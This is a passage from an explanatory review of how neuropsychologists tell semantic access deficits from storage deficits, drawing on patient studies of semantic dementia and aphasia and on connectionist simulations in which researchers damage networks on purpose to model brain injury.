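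**Word frequency.** In this model, a moderate loss of signal produces a frequency effect because rare words drop below the threshold first, whether the strength fell or the threshold rose. A missing frequency effect is good evidence for an access deficit only if storage damage never affects common and rare items equally. In real patients, the effect can also depend on the task, so the same patient could meet the frequency criterion on one task and fail it on another. Rogers and colleagues tested ten people with semantic aphasia and found that familiarity affected their naming and sorting when the task required specific distinctions, such as telling cheddar from brie, but not when a more general classification was enough.

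The category-knowledge test separates a weak signal from an absent one. A patient whose items are all weak gets 88% of category questions right and 60% of the detailed ones, while a patient with erased or disconnected items does about equally badly on both. Rogers and colleagues report that simulations of damaged knowledge and of unusually noisy processing give similar results. Both make it hard to retrieve the properties that distinguish an item from similar ones, especially when the item is unfamiliar. The test can therefore indicate storage damage only if the tester has another reason to rule out noise.

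Under every assumption considered here, a cue that reliably helps shows that some knowledge of the item survives. The item may still be damaged, however, because a cue raises accuracy on the weakened items from 60% to 88%. Knowledge may also survive when a cue fails, since the cue may have used the same broken link as the original question.

A large effect of presentation rate does not necessarily mean that recovery is abnormally slow. In the model, a patient with a weakened store has the same recovery time as a healthy person, yet the patient's accuracy rises from 27% to 60% when the pace slows. Healthy people lose only eight percentage points at the fast pace because their signals are usually well above the threshold.

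Very long pauses would be more informative. If the store is intact and slow recovery is the only fault, accuracy should return to normal after a long enough pause. If the store is weakened, accuracy should level off at 60% however long the pause. A patient whose accuracy levels off might still have a second access fault, but one whose accuracy returns to normal on particular items has very probably kept their knowledge of those items.

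The same reasoning applies to an experiment that varied how long patients could look at a picture. *Semantic Dementia Shows both Storage and Access Disorders of Semantic Memory* describes three patients who consistently failed certain items in both naming and matching but still knew others. When photographs of the items they still knew appeared for 20 milliseconds instead of 300, their naming fell sharply, and by more than in a comparison group with Alzheimer's disease. Reading aloud words in hiragana, a Japanese script that spells out sounds, suffered much less, so the patients could evidently still see brief displays. The paper infers an access disorder on top of the storage disorder, but a weakened store would be enough to explain the results, because an item that patients can name at 300 milliseconds may be only just above the threshold. In the threshold model, an item whose strength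 has fallen from 6 to 4.5 still gets a correct response 93% of the time. If a brief display takes 1.5 off the signal, accuracy on that item drops to 50%, while accuracy on an undamaged item falls only to 93%.

Item consistency is also still useful, within limits. If the same items keep failing after the tester has allowed for differences in difficulty, the damage probably affects particular items and not a process that all items share. *The relationship between response consistency in picture naming and storage impairment* (2019) reports a study of this kind, in which ten people with semantic dementia named pictures at three closely spaced sessions. The analysis controlled for word frequency, familiarity and the age at which people usually learn each word. These controls address the possibility that hard words fail more often, but they cannot separate erased items from items whose links are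 cut, since both give identical results in the table.

### From "access" to "refractory"

One way to answer Rapp and Caramazza is to make a weaker claim. In 1996 Warrington and Lisa Cipolotti compared patients on word-picture matching and described the contrast as one between "refractory" and "storage" deficits, using "refractory" in place of "access". Calling a deficit one of "access" implies that the knowledge is intact but cannot be retrieved. "Refractory" is closer to what a tester can observe, which is that the ability to respond drops after a response and recovers with time.

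The change makes the diagnosis easier to check, because a tester can vary the pause and measure the recovery. But theory is still needed, because a weakened store can produce a strong effect of pace even when recovery is normal. "Refractory" could also mean either that the item itself has to recover or that its competitors have to fade. Stephen Gotts and David Plaut later built a simulated network partly to address such questions of mechanism.

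The new label also leaves some patients without a diagnosis. In *Semantic access dysphasia resulting from left temporal lobe tumours*, Campanella, Mondani and colleagues (2009) found no effect of word frequency, as expected in an access deficit, but only very weak effects of presentation rate and of how far the test had progressed. They called this a non-refractory access deficit. Shallice, who helped originate the criteria, was a co-author, so he accepted an access deficit with almost none of the refractoriness that Warrington and Cipolotti had treated as its central sign.

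The 20 patients had gliomas, a type of brain tumour, in the temporal lobe. Campanella and colleagues tested them one or two days before surgery and again four to six days after it, using two tasks that involved matching spoken words to pictures. The proposed explanation was a disconnection between the areas that take in words and the semantic system. This is reasonable given where the tumours lay, but knowing that a disconnection has occurred is not enough to predict a patient's result on the consistency test. A disconnection that cut the links to particular words would make the patient fail on the same words each time, while one that made every link unreliable would make the failures vary from test to test.

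### Does a cluster of signs help?

Another defence is that each sign is ambiguous on its own, but few alternative explanations would produce all five signs of one deficit at once.

How much the five signs add in combination depends on whether they are independent. Suppose that each is twice as likely in an access deficit as in a storage deficit. If they are independent, observing all five favours an access deficit by 2⁵, or 32 to 1. If they all reflect one underlying quantity, such as how far the signal exceeds the threshold, four of them may add almost nothing to the first, and the odds stay near 2 to 1. In the threshold model, a benefit from cues and an advantage for category questions measure the same thing, so a tester who counted them as two signs would be overconfident.

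Combinations of the criteria can still rule out some kinds of damage. A patient who is inconsistent and does equally badly with common and rare words does not fit a store in which every item has lost the same amount of strength. For storage damage to produce that pattern in the model, the disease would have to remove 2.75 units of strength from each common word but only 1.75 from each rare one, leaving them all at 3.25. Such a disease is possible, but it seems contrived.

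Other pairs of impairments cannot be told apart however many signs are used. A fall of 2.2 in every strength gives the same scores on all five tests as a rise of 2.2 in the threshold, because every test measures the distance between strength and threshold. Defenders of the criteria can reply that brain damage doesn't take every form a model allows. A disease that kills cells where the brain stores concepts is more likely to weaken those concepts than to raise a threshold. This argument is good, and probably right for semantic dementia. But it relies on anatomy and on a theory of what the anterior temporal lobes do, and Rapp and Caramazza argued that the behavioural signs need such a theory.

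### Several faults under one name

Daniel Mirman and Allison Britt met the same difficulty when they reviewed two decades of further findings. In *Language in developmental and acquired disorders*, a blog post about the review, Mirman (2013) recalls that the task was hard because "access" is a vague term that researchers use for different things. They decided to start with the findings and then turn to the theories. Mirman considered it beyond dispute that there are at least two kinds of semantic impairment, one typical of semantic dementia and the other of aphasia after a stroke, whether or not one accepts the theory of access deficits.

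Mirman and Britt (2014), in *What we talk about when we talk about access deficits*, described four explanations that researchers had proposed for access deficits. Concepts may take too long to recover after use. They may become too active, so that one interferes with the next. The process that selects among competing concepts may be faulty. Or semantic control may be impaired. Each explanation fits some of the findings, but none covers them all. Slow recovery, for example, would readily explain the effect of longer pauses, while impaired control would explain why semantic difficulties tend to accompany wider problems with planning and attention. Mirman and Britt thought that slow recovery and faulty selection together could explain most of the findings, but left open whether access deficits are one syndrome, several subtypes or a variable collection of symptoms.

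A later theory divides the faults in another way. The review *Effect of Lexical-Semantic Cues during Real-Time Sentence Processing in Aphasia* reports that in 2019 Nozari described two people with aphasia who had opposite problems retrieving words. One could not activate the features of the intended word strongly enough, while the other activated them but could not suppress competing words. According to the review, Nozari's framework explains all the findings on word retrieval in aphasia. Even if it does, it assumes two separate faults, which supports the view that "access deficit" is not a single diagnosis.

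In the threshold model, weak activation lowers the signal, and poor suppression raises the threshold because the intended word has to exceed a more strongly activated competitor. The two can produce identical accuracy, but they should produce different errors. Someone whose signal is weak may say nothing, while someone who cannot suppress a competing word may say that word instead. Rogers and colleagues cite earlier work in which people with semantic aphasia made errors of association, such as calling a squirrel "nuts", much more often than people with semantic dementia, and less often gave no answer. Scoring answers only as right or wrong discards this information. Interpreting the errors still requires a theory. Rogers and colleagues attribute them to poor control, and their rarity in semantic dementia to the loss of the associations themselves, but on another account the two groups have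 damage to different kinds of knowledge.

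## Groups of patients: do the signs occur together?

A group study can measure how often the five signs of an access deficit occur together because it chooses patients on other grounds, such as their disease or a low score on a general test of meaning, and gives them all the same tests. Researchers cannot measure this in patients they picked for showing one of the signs. If the five signs share a cause, a patient who shows one should usually show the rest.

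### Semantic dementia compared with stroke

In 2006 Elizabeth Jefferies and Matthew Lambon Ralph compared people with semantic dementia and people with semantic aphasia who failed the same range of tests. Rogers and colleagues, who included Jefferies and Lambon Ralph, summarise the findings of that study and several related ones.

| Sign | Semantic dementia | Semantic aphasia |
|---|---|---|
| Same items fail on different tests | Usually | Much more variable |
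| Familiar items are easier to name | Strongly | Little or not at all |
| A correct cue helps | Little | Clearly |
| Worse understanding goes with worse planning and reasoning | No | Yes |

On a standard set of 64 pictures, the stroke patients named about 33% of both the familiar and the unfamiliar items, while the patients with semantic dementia did reliably better with the familiar ones. In groups with similar overall scores, patients with semantic dementia more often gave a name that was too general, such as "dog" for a dalmatian. Shallice's criterion of category knowledge would predict this error for a damaged store.

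*The relationship between response consistency in picture naming and storage impairment* provides firmer evidence on consistency. Its ten participants with semantic dementia were very consistent in which pictures they named correctly, beyond what the difficulty of the words could explain. They were less consistent in the kind of error they made. A patient who never named a picture correctly might give the name of a similar object at one session and no answer at the next. The proposed explanation is that once a patient has lost an object's distinctive features, several similar objects fit what remains about equally well.

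Four of the five signs thus distinguish the two diseases, at least on average. But this could happen even if the signs were unrelated within each disease. Semantic dementia and stroke damage different parts of the brain in different ways, and any two abilities that these differences affect will appear linked when researchers compare the groups. To show that two signs have a common cause, researchers need to find both in the same individuals.

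The evidence also comes from a small pool of patients. All ten people with semantic aphasia in the study by Rogers and colleagues had taken part in earlier research. Judging by initials and ages, seven were also among the 13 patients Thompson and colleagues tested. Jefferies and Lambon Ralph co-wrote both papers. Agreement between the two studies is therefore weaker support than it would be if separate teams had tested separate patients.

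### Who gets worse with repetition?

Thompson and colleagues looked for the remaining sign, refractoriness, in people they had not chosen for having it. Besides the 13 people with semantic aphasia, they tested eight with Wernicke's aphasia, in which people speak fluently but their speech is often garbled and they have trouble understanding spoken words.

On each trial the patient heard a word or saw a picture, then pointed to the match among four pictures of related objects, such as tools. Each object was the right answer once in each of four cycles. The next trial began as soon as the patient responded. Healthy people make almost no errors on this task and, if anything, get slightly faster with repetition.

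The 12 patients whose stroke had reached the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, did worse with repetition. As a group, they were less accurate in the last cycle than in the first, with both words and pictures. The nine patients whose damage was confined to the temporal and parietal lobes, further back, showed no reliable decline.

The pattern was less uniform in individuals. The decline was statistically significant in five of the eight people with semantic aphasia and prefrontal damage, and nearly significant in two more. None of the four people with Wernicke's aphasia and prefrontal damage declined significantly.

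The patients with prefrontal damage also had larger lesions, which could explain their decline. Thompson and colleagues found no significant correlation between lesion size and the change over cycles (0.27 for pictures and 0.30 for words). But with only 20 scanned patients, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, so they could have missed a moderate effect of lesion size.

They also checked whether success on an item in one cycle predicted success on the same item in the next. This lets us compare two signs in the same people.

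| Patients | Decline over cycles | Consistent items across cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic aphasia, prefrontal damage (8) | Yes | No |
| Semantic aphasia, damage further back (5) | No | Some, with pictures only |
| Wernicke's aphasia, prefrontal damage (4) | Not individually | Yes |
| Wernicke's aphasia, damage further back (4) | No | Yes, the most of any group |

In the first row, refractoriness and inconsistency occur together, as the criteria predict. But both measures come from the same responses, and the interference that lowers accuracy could also change which items patients get right from one presentation to the next. The two signs are therefore not independent evidence.

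Only two of the 13 people with semantic aphasia showed any effect of word frequency when choosing synonyms, and one of those two did better with rare words. So at least three of the five without prefrontal damage must have lacked a frequency effect, yet none of the five declined with repetition. The three people with Wernicke's aphasia who took the synonym test also showed no frequency effect, although consistency was typical of their group. A tester who relied on frequency would diagnose an access deficit in these three, while one who relied on consistency might suspect a damaged store.

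The pause experiments left open whether the item itself has to recover or its competitors have to fade. As the cycles went on, patients increasingly repeated their previous choice. This suggests that they had trouble letting go of the last answer, which favours the explanation that competitors have to fade. The scans also support the view that these patients still have their knowledge, since the lower part of the anterior temporal lobe, which semantic dementia destroys, was intact in every patient with a scan.

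### Semantic control

Rogers and colleagues explain the difference between the two diseases with a theory called controlled semantic cognition. On this theory, regions across the brain hold different aspects of a concept, such as a robin's shape, colour, song and name. A hub in the anterior temporal lobes connects these aspects and represents similar things with similar patterns of activity. A separate control system, in frontal, temporal and parietal areas, directs activity towards the information relevant to the task.

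Semantic dementia damages the hub, which distorts its patterns and blurs similar concepts together. Semantic aphasia leaves the hub intact but damages control, which makes activity in the network noisy. Noise can also blur similar concepts, so the theory predicts that the two groups will often make the same mistakes. But people with semantic aphasia should do especially badly when a task demands more control, as when they have to hold back a habitual response or choose among many possible answers or very similar ones.

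A simple access deficit does not depend on the task in this way. If retrieval from an intact store has become unreliable, a patient should be liable to fail any question that needs the stored fact. If the problem is in controlling retrieval, a patient may fail one question about an object and then pass another about the same object that involves less competition between possible answers.

The theory could also explain why familiarity helps people with semantic aphasia to name specific kinds of thing but not more general ones. A common word such as "bird", which is also British slang for a woman, brings competing meanings to mind, while more specific names have fewer meanings. With specific names, the benefit of familiarity was about as large as in semantic dementia.

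Rogers and colleagues compared 15 people with semantic dementia and ten with semantic aphasia, though not everyone completed every task. One task was to sort pictures into fairly specific groups, such as land, water and air creatures. Scores on this task did not distinguish the two patient groups. Both groups sorted 91% of typical and moderately typical items correctly. On atypical items, semantic aphasia patients scored 69%, semantic dementia patients 64% and healthy people 98%. Familiarity did not reliably affect either patient group's scores.

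In another task, patients had a minute to list as many members of a category as they could, or as many words beginning with a given letter. In the category task, 5% of the answers from people with semantic dementia were wrong or repeated, compared with 3% for healthy people. For people with semantic aphasia, the figure was 35% for broad categories such as animals and 44% for narrower ones such as birds. One patient, asked for birds, went from "parrot" to "monkey, koala, cat, dog". In the letter task, the error rate was 34% in semantic aphasia and 8% in semantic dementia. Listing words by their first letter needs little knowledge of meaning, so the high error rate in semantic aphasia points to a problem with control.

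A task that needs detailed knowledge but little control would be a harder test of the control theory. In *Demonstrating the Qualitative Differences between Semantic Aphasia and Semantic Dementia*, Noonan, Garrard and colleagues (2013) showed patients a picture of a real object next to one with altered features, and asked which was real. People with semantic aphasia after a stroke did relatively well and people with semantic dementia did badly, although the two groups had similar semantic impairments on other tests. The control theory explains the success of the semantic aphasia group, since the right answer was in front of them with only one alternative. A general retrieval fault with an intact store would not easily explain it, because they still had to retrieve what the object looks like.

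Rogers and colleagues argue that semantic aphasia is a semantic disorder, not just poor planning combined with poor speech. They point out that fluent and non-fluent patients behaved alike, and that people with the frontal form of frontotemporal dementia often do well on semantic tasks despite clear problems with planning. It would also be hard to explain through a general executive problem why the effect of an item's typicality on performance varied from task to task.

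A more serious weakness is that the theory is compatible with several different results. In naming, people with semantic dementia did better with typical members of a category, while people with semantic aphasia showed no difference. This contrast between the groups was only marginally significant. According to the theory, noise should favour typical items in semantic aphasia, but competition from similar items should work against them. Nobody knows how strong each effect is, so the theory could also have explained a small advantage for typical items or even a small disadvantage. Rogers and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not specify how control and stored knowledge interact, and that exact predictions would require a working computer model.

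Experiments on healthy people have given the theory little support. If the theory is right about the control areas, briefly disrupting them should slow difficult semantic decisions more than easy ones. *Evaluating semantic control with transcranial magnetic stimulation* pools 16 studies that tested this with magnetic pulses to the head, in a total of 313 people. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.25), which is not reliably different from zero. Results varied widely between studies, and brief stimulation may be too weak to mimic a stroke that destroys much of a lobe. A small effect remains possible, but the evidence for semantic control still comes mainly from patients.

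### Weak activation and weak inhibition

Control can also fail at a later stage, when a person knows what an object is and has to choose a word for it. In *The dual origin of semantic errors in access deficit*, Nozari compared two people who had this problem after a stroke. X.R., a 56-year-old woman, and Q.D., a 65-year-old man, each scored 27 out of 28 on a picture test of meaning and matched almost every spoken word to its picture. When they named 444 pictures twice, X.R. was right 63% of the time and Q.D. 50%. Most of their wrong words were related in meaning to the right one.

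X.R. tended to answer slowly and with a single word. Q.D. answered faster and often gave several related words, such as "orange", "peach" and "no, apple" for a watermelon. Nozari attributed X.R.'s errors to weak activation and Q.D.'s to weak inhibition, and chose four tests to distinguish these causes.

| Test | X.R. | Q.D. | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of word list remembered well enough to answer a category question | 2.5 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
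| Extra time when a coloured square appeared on the side opposite its button | 67 ms | 171 ms | 72 ms |
| Errors with a misleading first sound that named the suggested rival | 2 of 8 | 13 of 13 | No errors |
| Extra errors from swapping the names of two unrelated pictures | 23 points | 30 points | 3 points |
| Extra errors from swapping the names of two related pictures | 6 points | 53 points | At most 3 points |

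The first test requires a person to keep words and their meanings active, and only X.R. scored clearly below the healthy range. The second involves no language, so Q.D.'s slowness suggests a difficulty with inhibition that extends beyond words.

The misleading cues produced the errors expected from each fault. Q.D.'s errors were always the rival that the cue suggested, whereas X.R. usually said nothing.

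In the swapping tests, the patient had to call a car "pig" and a pig "car", or do the same with a related pair such as a cat and a dog. Related pairs helped X.R. but made Q.D. perform much worse. The related picture probably added some activation to the word X.R. was trying to find, while for Q.D. it probably strengthened a competing word that he could not suppress.

X.R. and Q.D. are only two patients, so their cases cannot show how common either fault is. Nozari defines an access deficit as a failure to get from intact meanings to intact words. X.R. and Q.D. scored almost perfectly on tests of meaning that use only pictures, whereas people with semantic aphasia fail these tests.

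Nozari's figures also expose a problem with how researchers judge consistency. The measure was Cronbach's alpha, which rises towards 1 as the two sessions agree more closely. It was 0.69 for X.R. and 0.66 for Q.D., and Nozari concluded that neither patient was highly consistent, as expected in an access deficit. If a patient's total score is about the same at both sessions, an alpha of a corresponds to a correlation r between them of

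r = a ÷ (2 − a)

and therefore to a contingency coefficient of

C = r ÷ √(1 + r²)

This gives a C of about 0.47 for X.R. and 0.44 for Q.D. Warrington and Shallice's patient S.B.Y. had values of 0.48 for pictures and 0.33 for spoken names, which they took as evidence of a damaged store. Researchers have therefore drawn opposite diagnoses from similar amounts of consistency. Without an agreed cut-off, a tester who expects one deficit can easily read a middling value as confirming it.

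### Signs of both deficits in one disease

The contrast between semantic dementia and stroke is blurred because some people with semantic dementia also seem to show signs of an access deficit. The three patients in *Semantic Dementia Shows both Storage and Access Disorders of Semantic Memory*, women aged 59, 69 and 84, seemed to have both kinds of deficit. Besides the effect of brief displays, their results for some items differed between words and pictures, which suggested that some of the knowledge was present but hard to reach.

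The scores weaken the argument from brief displays. When photographs appeared for 20 milliseconds instead of 300, the three women's naming fell from 30% to 20%, from 80% to 40% and from 80% to 30%. They lost about 33 percentage points on average, while the six people with Alzheimer's disease in the comparison group lost 36, falling from 93% to 57%. The women lost more only as a proportion of their scores at 300 milliseconds. One of them read words aloud better at 20 milliseconds (80%) than at 300 (60%), so the scores are probably quite noisy. The paper includes two other possible explanations: the shorter display may just have been harder, and poor executive function could have contributed. These three cases do not establish that access and storage problems can coexist, although that is a reasonable conclusion.

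Alzheimer's disease is harder to classify. In 1992 Hodges, Salmon and Butters asked in a paper's title whether its semantic impairment was a "failure of access or degraded knowledge". Luzzi and colleagues report that many researchers favour degraded knowledge. Yet the six patients in the comparison group named nine of ten drawings on average and matched all of them to words. Three missed one drawing each, then named it when given its first sound. This looks like difficulty finding words, but the test used only ten drawings and scores were nearly perfect, so it could easily have missed a loss of more detailed knowledge. Results from patients at one stage of the disease also may not hold at other stages.

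Logopenic progressive aphasia shows why the stage of a disease matters. People with this degenerative disease have trouble finding single words and repeating sentences. Luzzi and colleagues attribute the word-finding problem to difficulty retrieving words, not to loss of their meaning. But as the disease progresses, the damage spreads to temporal areas that process meaning, and a semantic impairment may appear. An examiner could therefore correctly diagnose an access deficit in the first year and a storage deficit several years later.

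### Relearning in semantic dementia

Graham and colleagues found that people with semantic dementia make short-lived gains with practice. Luzzi and colleagues also cite an early study by Swales and Johnson, in which one patient relearned some lost information after a lot of repetition.

Semantic dementia damages episodic memory less than semantic memory, so a patient might relearn words by remembering the practice sessions and the particular pictures. According to Luzzi and colleagues, earlier studies concluded that new learning in these patients depends heavily on intact perception and on familiarity with the materials. Such learning would tie a word closely to the practised picture, so generalisation should be limited. A patient who had relearned "kettle" from one photograph might still fail to name a different kettle.

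Luzzi and colleagues taught 12 patients with semantic dementia invented names for abstract figures, so their experiment measures new learning, not relearning. The dementia was mild in eight patients and moderate in four. Some trained at a clinic for 12 sessions of 45 minutes, and others practised at home with a carer for three half-hour sessions a week over 12 weeks. The home schedule involved twice as many hours, but the researchers found no difference between the two schedules in these small groups.

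A week after training, even patients with mild semantic dementia were worse than the healthy group at naming the figures. But they did not differ significantly from that group when they heard a name and had to pick the right figure out of five. Three months later they were worse at this too. Patients with moderate semantic dementia did worse than those with the mild form at both times, and one declined the later test because he could not remember any of the items.

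The patients' comments suggest how they had learned. Even those with severe impairments could recall exactly where a figure had appeared, such as third on the second sheet. Three patients with moderate semantic dementia could write down some names and draw some figures but had trouble matching the names to the figures. One said he couldn't tell "which figure corresponds to a given name".

Luzzi and colleagues conclude that semantic dementia disrupts both the learning and the storage of semantic knowledge, and that the learning patients can still do may take place within semantic memory. Their main evidence is a correlation of 0.94 between naming the new figures and naming real objects. But the mild group named about 43 of 80 real objects on average, and the moderate group about three. With two groups so far apart, the correlation could be very high even if the two abilities were unrelated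 within each group. The patients' accurate memory for positions also fits better with learning outside semantic memory.

Invented names could still provide the baseline that studies of relearning need. An experimenter could teach the same patients two lists on the same schedule, one of words they had lost and one of invented words of similar length. If the patients learned the lost words faster, an effect called savings, some trace of those words must have survived. That trace might be only of how the words sound, so the experimenter would also need to test whether the patients had regained any knowledge of the objects beyond what they were taught.

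## Artificial networks damaged on purpose: simulations of brain injury

A clinician has to infer the damage from a patient's answers and has no independent way to check the diagnosis. An experimenter can instead train a simulated network on a task such as naming, damage a chosen part of it, and give it the tests that a patient would take. Because experimenters know which part they damaged, they can check whether the scores alone would have led to the right diagnosis.

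Most of these networks are connectionist, meaning that many simple units pass activity to one another through weighted connections. Training adjusts the weights, as it does in a language model, but these networks are far smaller.

A simulation can show what follows from a theory of storage, but not that the theory is true. Shtyrov, Efremov and colleagues (2023), in *Breakdown of category-specific word representations in a brain-constrained neurocomputational model*, find a "somewhat circular logic" in many simulations of semantic dementia. The modeller decides that one group of units, standing for the anterior temporal lobe, holds the meanings of words, then damages the network, sees activity in that group deteriorate, and concludes that comprehension has suffered. If the brain spreads meanings over many areas, activity in one of them is a poor measure of comprehension. Simulation is still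 a good response to Rapp and Caramazza's objection that the criteria depend on an unstated theory of storage, because building a network requires stating one.

### A network that turns letters into meanings

In 1991 Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice published a simulation of deep dyslexia, an acquired reading disorder in which people make errors of meaning, such as reading "river" as "ocean". These patients nearly always make visual errors too, giving a word that looks like the right one. This was puzzling because errors of meaning suggest a fault in the semantic system, while visual errors suggest a fault in processing the letters.

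The network had 28 units for letters in particular positions, 40 intermediate units, and 68 units for features of meaning. The meaning units exchanged activity with 60 "clean-up" units. Hinton and Shallice trained the network on 40 short words from five categories, including animals, foods and body parts.

When the network receives the letters of "cat", the intermediate units first produce a rough version of the word's meaning. The clean-up loop then corrects this pattern step by step until it stops changing. This stable pattern is called an attractor, and all the rough patterns that lead to it form its basin.

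Hinton and Shallice damaged the connections from letters to intermediate units, those from intermediate units to meanings, or the clean-up loop. They did this by cutting a small share of the connections, removing a small share of the units, or adding random noise (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020, *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*). Damage in each of these places produced visual errors (such as "cot" for "cat"), semantic errors (such as "dog"), and errors that were both visual and semantic (such as "rat").

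Attractors explain how damage to the meaning system can cause a visual error. "Cat" and "cot" differ by one letter, so they produce similar rough patterns, which the intact clean-up loop separates. Damage to the loop shifts the borders between basins, so the pattern for "cat" may fall into the basin of "cot" even though the network processed every letter correctly.

A tester who took visual errors as proof of a fault near the letters would therefore have misdiagnosed this network. The place of the lesion did bias the mix of errors, as lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh note, but a bias in the mix is much weaker evidence than a type of error that only one lesion can produce. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, traced the symptoms to four properties of such networks:

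- Letters and meanings are both patterns spread over many units.
- The network learns by many small corrections to its weights.
- Word meanings are attractors.
- Concrete words have more features of meaning than abstract words.

In Plaut and Shallice's simulations, the effect of concreteness indicated the place of damage better than the type of error did. Damage to the pathway from letters to meanings usually hurt abstract words more, while severe damage to the clean-up loop could hurt concrete words more. Because only severe damage to the loop had this effect, a tester would need to know how severe the damage was before using the contrast.

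A mix of visual and semantic errors does not prove that a network is damaged. *Attractor dynamics in word recognition* reports that an intact network of this type makes the same mix when its input is degraded. Healthy people also make both kinds of error when they try to recognise the meaning of degraded words. The distinctive combination comes from the attractors, and almost any disturbance before the network reaches one can produce it.

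### Synaptic depression and the two deficits

Hinton and Shallice built their simulation to explain a reading disorder, and it had no equivalent of refractoriness. In 2002 Stephen Gotts and David Plaut proposed a mechanism for refractoriness in *The impact of synaptic depression following brain damage*. They wanted to explain the contrast between patients with access deficits and patients with storage deficits that Warrington and Cipolotti had reported in 1996. The two groups differed in consistency and in the effects of word frequency and pace, much as Shallice's criteria predict. Related pictures also lowered the scores of the access group but not the storage group.

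Gotts and Plaut's explanation starts with the synapse, the junction where one nerve cell passes a signal to another. *Excessive Attractor Instability Accounts for Semantic Priming in Schizophrenia*, which describes a different model with the same mechanism, explains that each spike, or firing, uses up a fraction of the synapse's available resources. If the cell keeps firing, its effect on the next cell weakens until it reaches a plateau. The synapse then recovers over hundreds of milliseconds or even seconds. This temporary weakening is called synaptic depression.

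A simple equation describes the process. Let x be the share of a synapse's full strength that is available, r the number of spikes per second, u the fraction of the remaining strength that each spike uses, and τ the time that governs recovery. Then

change in x per second = (1 − x) ÷ τ − u·r·x

The first term restores the synapse towards full strength and the second depletes it. At the plateau the two balance, which gives

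x = 1 ÷ (1 + u·r·τ)

If w is the weight the connection acquired through learning, the signal that gets through is w·r·x. The equation separates a lasting quantity, w, from a temporary one, x.

Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as acetylcholine, that adjust how strongly large populations of nerve cells respond. In Gotts and Plaut's account, they normally strengthen signals and limit synaptic depression. According to Dyson and colleagues' summary of the theory, damage causes an access deficit when it disrupts this regulation and a storage deficit when it destroys the connections that hold concepts together.

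An example with invented numbers shows what the loss of regulation could do. Suppose τ is 2 seconds and a cell fires 10 times a second until the synapse reaches its plateau. Each spike uses 1% of the remaining strength with normal neuromodulation and 10% with disturbed neuromodulation.

| | Normal | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Strength at the plateau | 83% | 33% |
| Strength after a 1-second pause | 90% | 60% |
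| Strength after a 5-second pause | 99% | 95% |
| Extra signal at the plateau if the cell fires twice as fast | 71% | 20% |

This explains the effect of pace, because the disturbed synapse is nearly as strong as the normal one at a slow pace but has lost 40% of its strength at a fast pace. Related pictures are harder because they share many features, so recognising a lion depletes synapses needed to recognise a tiger. A lion and a teapot share few features and so interfere less with each other. Answers also become inconsistent between sessions, because success on the tiger depends on which items came just before it, and the order may change.

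The last row of the table suggests why common words lose their advantage. Words that appear more often in training develop stronger connections, so the cells they activate fire faster. Faster firing normally sends a much larger signal, but when synaptic depression is severe, it mostly depletes the synapse sooner.

Cutting connections has the opposite effects. The cut is permanent, so a longer pause does not help and the same items tend to fail each time. Common words are more likely to survive because their connections were stronger before the damage.

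Gotts and Plaut's theory therefore accounts for three of Shallice's five criteria (item consistency, word frequency and presentation rate) and for the effect of related pictures. It does not account for the other two in the same way, because the task they simulated, word-picture matching, involves no cues and no separate questions about an item's category.

The theory is a partial answer to Rapp and Caramazza. It gives an explicit account of storage and damage that predicts several of the signs, but a different account could still predict different signs. It also doesn't easily explain some of the patients' behaviour. If the synapses that represent the lion are depleted, the patient should be less likely to choose the lion again, yet the patients tested by Thompson and colleagues increasingly repeated their previous choice. Depletion might weaken the response to the new word so much that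 activity left over from the last trial determines the choice. That explanation is plausible, but it brings back the competition between items that synaptic depression was supposed to replace. A drug trial would test the theory more directly, since a drug that restores the missing neuromodulator should help patients with an access deficit much more than those with a storage deficit.

*Concepts, Control, and Context* (2018) describes a later simulation that damaged either the stored representations or the process that controls their retrieval. The two kinds of damage affected word comprehension differently, depending on how common the words were, how easily they brought an image to mind, and how varied their contexts were. The results closely matched those of people with semantic dementia and semantic aphasia. But both kinds of damage had similar effects on judgements about whether things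 belonged to the same category or went together in some other way, so a tester could not have used those judgements alone to tell which part of this network was faulty.

### The method of damage and the training set

Modellers have several ways to damage a network, and Guest and colleagues describe five:

- Severing sets a random share of the weights to zero.
- Weight noise adds a random amount to every weight.
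- Ablation silences a random share of the units.
- Activity noise adds a random amount to the activity of the units.
- Scaling multiplies every weight by the same number between zero and one.

Scaling has the same effect as making every unit respond less strongly to its input, which is one way to simulate a loss of neuromodulators.

Early studies suggested that the method of damage hardly mattered. Plaut and Shallice found equivalent deficits whether they severed connections, removed units or added noise to the weights. Most later modellers used one method without comparing it with others. Matthew Lambon Ralph and colleagues then argued that the method could explain the difference between semantic dementia and herpes simplex encephalitis. They trained a network with a central hub for meaning. Severing its connections impaired naming in general, as semantic dementia usually does, while adding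 noise to the weights impaired the naming of animals more than artefacts. The pattern produced by noise resembles that of people who have had herpes simplex encephalitis, such as J.B.R., who could identify very few living things.

Guest and colleagues rebuilt this simulation twice, and only one version reproduced the finding. The results differed because they had trained the two networks on different sets of items. When they trained the network on the items from an earlier version of the same model and then severed connections, it had more trouble with artefacts than with animals, the reverse of the encephalitis pattern.

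Two statistical properties of the training items, both unrelated to the injury, produced these effects. One was how often features occurred together within a category. If animals share many features, their patterns lie close together, and a little noise can turn one animal's pattern into another's. The other was the average number of features per item, which the original paper had not discussed.

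The method of damage mattered much less in a second network, which Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut had built to simulate routine sequences of actions. Every form of damage except scaling had equivalent effects in that network. Guest and colleagues conclude that when different kinds of damage produce different deficits, the cause is probably the regularities in what the network learned.

This complicates diagnosis, because a clinician knows little about a patient's "training set". Nobody recorded how many animals and how many tools J.B.R. had learned about, or in what detail. Two people with the same lesion could have different deficits because they had learned different things.

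The effect of damage also depends on chance. There are an enormous number of ways to sever 20% of a network's connections, and some do more harm than others. Modellers therefore damage the network many times at each level of severity and average the results, as Guest and colleagues recommend. A patient has only one lesion, so an odd pattern in a single patient may reflect which connections happened to be lost, and a theory should not have to explain every detail of it.

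### Retraining some items and recovering others

In 1986 Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski described a network that had learned to link 20 written words to patterns of meaning. They added noise to its weights, which caused errors, and then retrained it on 18 of the words. Its performance on the two words left out also improved. The links between spellings and meanings were arbitrary, so the 18 retrained words held no information about the meanings of the other two.

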